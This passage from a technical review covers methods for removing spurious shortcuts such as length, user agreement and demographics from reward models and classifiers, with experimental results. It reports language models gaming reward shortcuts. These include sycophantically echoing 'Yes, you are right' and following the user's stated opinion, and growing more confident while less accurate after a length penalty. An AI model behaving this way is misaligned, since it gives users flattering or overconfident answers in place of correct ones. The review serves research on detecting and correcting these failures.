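Real errors probably fall mostly on close decisions, where they do more damage than random errors. When Wu swapped the preferences in the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in reward, the model reversed 40% of the clean model's preferences, compared with 20% after random swaps at the same rate. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), which studies reinforcement learning outside language models, found that wrong preferences and distracting features together greatly reduced performance.

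### Penalising dependence on a recorded attribute

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, bring the MMD penalty to reward models. They sort the answers into bins by the attribute, such as length, and minimise

preference loss + λ Σ_{m,m′} MMD(P_m(r), P_{m′}(r)),

where P_m(r) is the distribution of rewards in bin m. With 60 bins, which they use for demographic attributes, the penalty compares 1,770 different pairs of bins.

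In their causal graph, the text influences the preference, so the task is causal, unlike the bird and X-ray examples. The attribute also has a direct arrow to the recorded preference, because annotators may favour an answer just because it is long. Based on this graph, they aim for marginal independence between reward and attribute. They also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers.

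Wrong preferences should affect the two versions of the penalty differently. The unconditional penalty uses only the answers and their attributes, so wrong preferences affect training only through the preference loss. However, if longer answers tend to be better, this penalty also suppresses real differences in quality. The conditional penalty relies on the recorded choices, so errors in those choices mix better and worse answers in both of its sets, just as wrong class labels contaminated the within-class penalty for images.

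Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of attribute with Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters:

- **Agreement with the user.** They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest.
- **Length.** They trained on the Alpaca preference data.
- **Topic.** They turned film, restaurant and shoe reviews into preference pairs, with the correct sentiment as the chosen answer. In each training set, every positive review mentioned one particular topic, such as food.
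- **Demographic groups.** They used 35,567 HH-RLHF examples that mention attributes such as age, race or gender.

The next table shows some results after reinforcement learning with each reward model. The discrimination score measures how strongly demographic details affect decisions, and lower is better.

| Measure | Ordinary | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase | 92.7% | 19.8% | 62.6% |
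| Accuracy, restaurant reviews that mention price | 71.5% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| Accuracy, film reviews that mention music | 74.0% | 55.7% | 88.4% |
| Accuracy, shoe reviews that mention size | 54.1% | 85.9% | 53.3% |
| Discrimination score | 0.121 | 0.084 | 0.058 |

Both penalties gave a better trade-off between length and win rate than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Neither penalty was best throughout. On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias, but accuracy was not far above guessing. In the agreement test's prompt template, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is harmless and the test doesn't show whether the model would endorse a false claim.

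### Separating length from quality

ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L), and fits their sum to the human choices. An added loss,

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length),

pushes the correlation with length out of the first output and into the second. Another term keeps the two outputs' weights perpendicular. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score. Where Wang and colleagues compare whole distributions, this loss targets only linear correlation, but in practice the rank correlation disappeared as well. Kendall's τ, a measure of rank correlation, fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

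Accuracy on pairs where people chose the shorter answer rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below half. Wrong preference labels could explain this. If annotators err at random, regardless of length, the calculation used for the bird groups implies that an error rate of 10% would make 21% of the recorded choices of shorter answers wrong. An error rate of 25% would make 60% of them wrong, so a perfect judge of quality would agree with only 40%. If annotators instead err mainly by choosing the longer answer, a form of group-dependent noise, the choices of shorter answers are reliable and the low accuracy is a real failure. Only relabelling such pairs more carefully could show which is true.

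Neither Wang and colleagues nor ODIN varied the rate of wrong preferences. Wu did, but tested only ordinary reward models. So none of these studies tested attribute supervision with a known amount of preference noise.

### Training on edited answers

Another approach changes the training pairs. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In the paper's simplified model, a shortcut such as length can enter in two ways. Chosen answers may be longer on average, or length may be correlated with real quality, so that training attributes some of quality's effect to length. Both are properties of the data source, so collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't remove the shortcut.

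Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious attribute, and to pick the winner of each at random. If m is the difference in reward between the two versions, the average loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

This loss is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at m = 2, so training on ties pushes the model to score both versions alike. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) create ties by editing the chosen answer in existing pairs. They find that using the ties with the largest reward differences reduces reliance on the shortcut about as much as using a larger random selection.

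Ties should be robust to wrong preferences. Each tie pairs an answer with an edited copy of itself, so it remains valid even if the annotator chose the worse answer in the original pair, provided the edit leaves the quality unchanged. However, the original pairs stay in the training data, with their errors.

Developers may not even need to name the spurious attribute. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires no knowledge of such attributes. It uses a language model to identify what makes an answer good, then edits answers along those criteria. It also adds pairs of answers that are labeled as ties and differ mainly in other respects.

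### When one shortcut replaces another

Correcting for length can make a model worse in ways that a test of length bias would miss. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a length penalty subtracted from its reward. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Reinforcement learning without the penalty caused neither change. The researchers attribute this to several spurious features being correlated with quality and with each other, so that suppressing one pushes the model toward exploiting another.

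They also prove that evaluating a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it, even if the true quality of every answer is known. A language model trained on the new rewards will produce different answers, and developers have to examine those. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to establish that the correction succeeded.

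### Labels from a weaker model

Human labels are scarce for some tasks, so developers may train a strong model (the student) on labels from a weaker one (the teacher). The student often becomes more accurate than the teacher, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, its errors fall mainly on minority examples. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines whether the student still improves on the teacher in this case.

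Their theory concerns linear regression on fixed features. Let a be the minority share in the teacher's training data, b the share in the data it labels for the student, and t the share in the test data. Suppose the student represents the background in a way unrelated to the teacher's, and has plenty of teacher-labelled examples. Apart from a common factor, the two models' errors are then

- p + (t − a)²D for the teacher,
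- 1 + (b − a)²D for the student,

where p, which is at least 2, reflects how complicated the teacher's representation of the background is, and D measures how far apart the two groups are in that representation.

The second term comes from the shortcut. Because the student can't reproduce how the teacher's errors vary with the background, it learns their average over its own training data. That average is smallest when the student's data have the same mix of groups as the teacher's. With a = 5% and a balanced test set, the term is zero for a student whose data also contain 5% minority examples, but as large as the teacher's for a student with balanced data. If a = 40% and b = 10%, the student does worse than its teacher once D exceeds 12.5(p − 1), no matter how many labels it gets.

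Balancing the student's data can therefore backfire, although it helps when the labels are correct. Experiments on Waterbirds and three other image datasets were consistent with this. Making the student's data more balanced reduced its advantage over a teacher trained on imbalanced data, but helped the student when the teacher's data were balanced too. These experiments used frozen vision models and trained only the last layer, so they don't show what happens when developers train a whole language model on another model's labels.

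The proposed remedy needs no group labels and retrains the student on the examples it is most confident about, with the loss (1 − p_label^q)/q, where p_label is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label and q is between 0 and 1. At q = 1, this is half the mean absolute error that END uses, so it also reduces the influence of labels that contradict a confident prediction. Compared with ordinary training on the teacher's labels, the average relative increase in worst-group accuracy was 21% on Waterbirds, 4% on a dataset of faces and 8% on pictures of cats and dogs. When the teacher was biased and the student's data balanced, part of the benefit came from discarding minority examples, which made the student's data more like the teacher's.

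### Rewriting the shortcut when the model makes a prediction

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* averages a trained model's predictions over versions of the input in which an editor, usually another language model, has changed the shortcut. To get the probabilities right as well as the ranking, the average must weight each version by the probability of its shortcut value in the training data, given the relevant content.

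For example, suppose the shortcut matches the class 90% of the time, the classes are equally common, and the relevant content of a text gives it an 80% chance of belonging to class 1. The model would predict 97% for one version and 31% for the other. The plain average of these predictions is 64%, but weighting them 74% and 26% gives the correct 80%.

The method can estimate these weights from the probability that the trained model assigns to each version of the text. This works only if the model has learned how common such texts were in training and the edits are equally natural. A procedure called Select-CTTA checks for signs that these conditions fail, such as weights that almost always favour the same version, and uses equal weights if it finds them.

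The researchers tested six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. One task was to judge whether a mathematical solution was correct, with the user's stated opinion as the shortcut. The other was to distinguish attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. Each shortcut was 95% reliable in the fine-tuning data and reversed in the test data. The table gives the average AUROC.

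| Training | Task | No correction | Select-CTTA | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on texts and labels | Mathematics | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Fine-tuned on texts and labels | Occupation | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Fine-tuned on labels only | Mathematics | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Fine-tuned on labels only | Occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| No fine-tuning | Mathematics | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
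| No fine-tuning | Occupation | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the uncorrected models mostly ranked the examples backwards. On mathematics, they ranked them backwards even without fine-tuning, so they already tended to follow the user's opinion.

The method assumes that someone knows the shortcut and all its values, and that the editor changes nothing else. An opinion or a pronoun is easy to replace, but Wang and colleagues point out that length is much harder to change because a response half as long will usually differ in content too.

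The corrected predictions still depend on the training labels. The paper doesn't test wrong labels, though its argument extends to some kinds of label error. If a share η of the training labels is wrong at random, a model that would have predicted p predicts η + (1 − 2η)p. With 20% errors, the plain average of 64% in the example becomes 58%. Higher values of p still give higher predictions, so the ranking stays the same for any error rate below one half. It also stays the same if the error rate depends on the shortcut, as long as the two classes' error rates add up to less than 1 for each shortcut value.

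This argument holds only if data is unlimited and the errors are unrelated to the rest of the content. If the people who graded the training solutions often missed a particular kind of algebra mistake, the model would learn to accept that mistake, whatever opinion the editor inserted.
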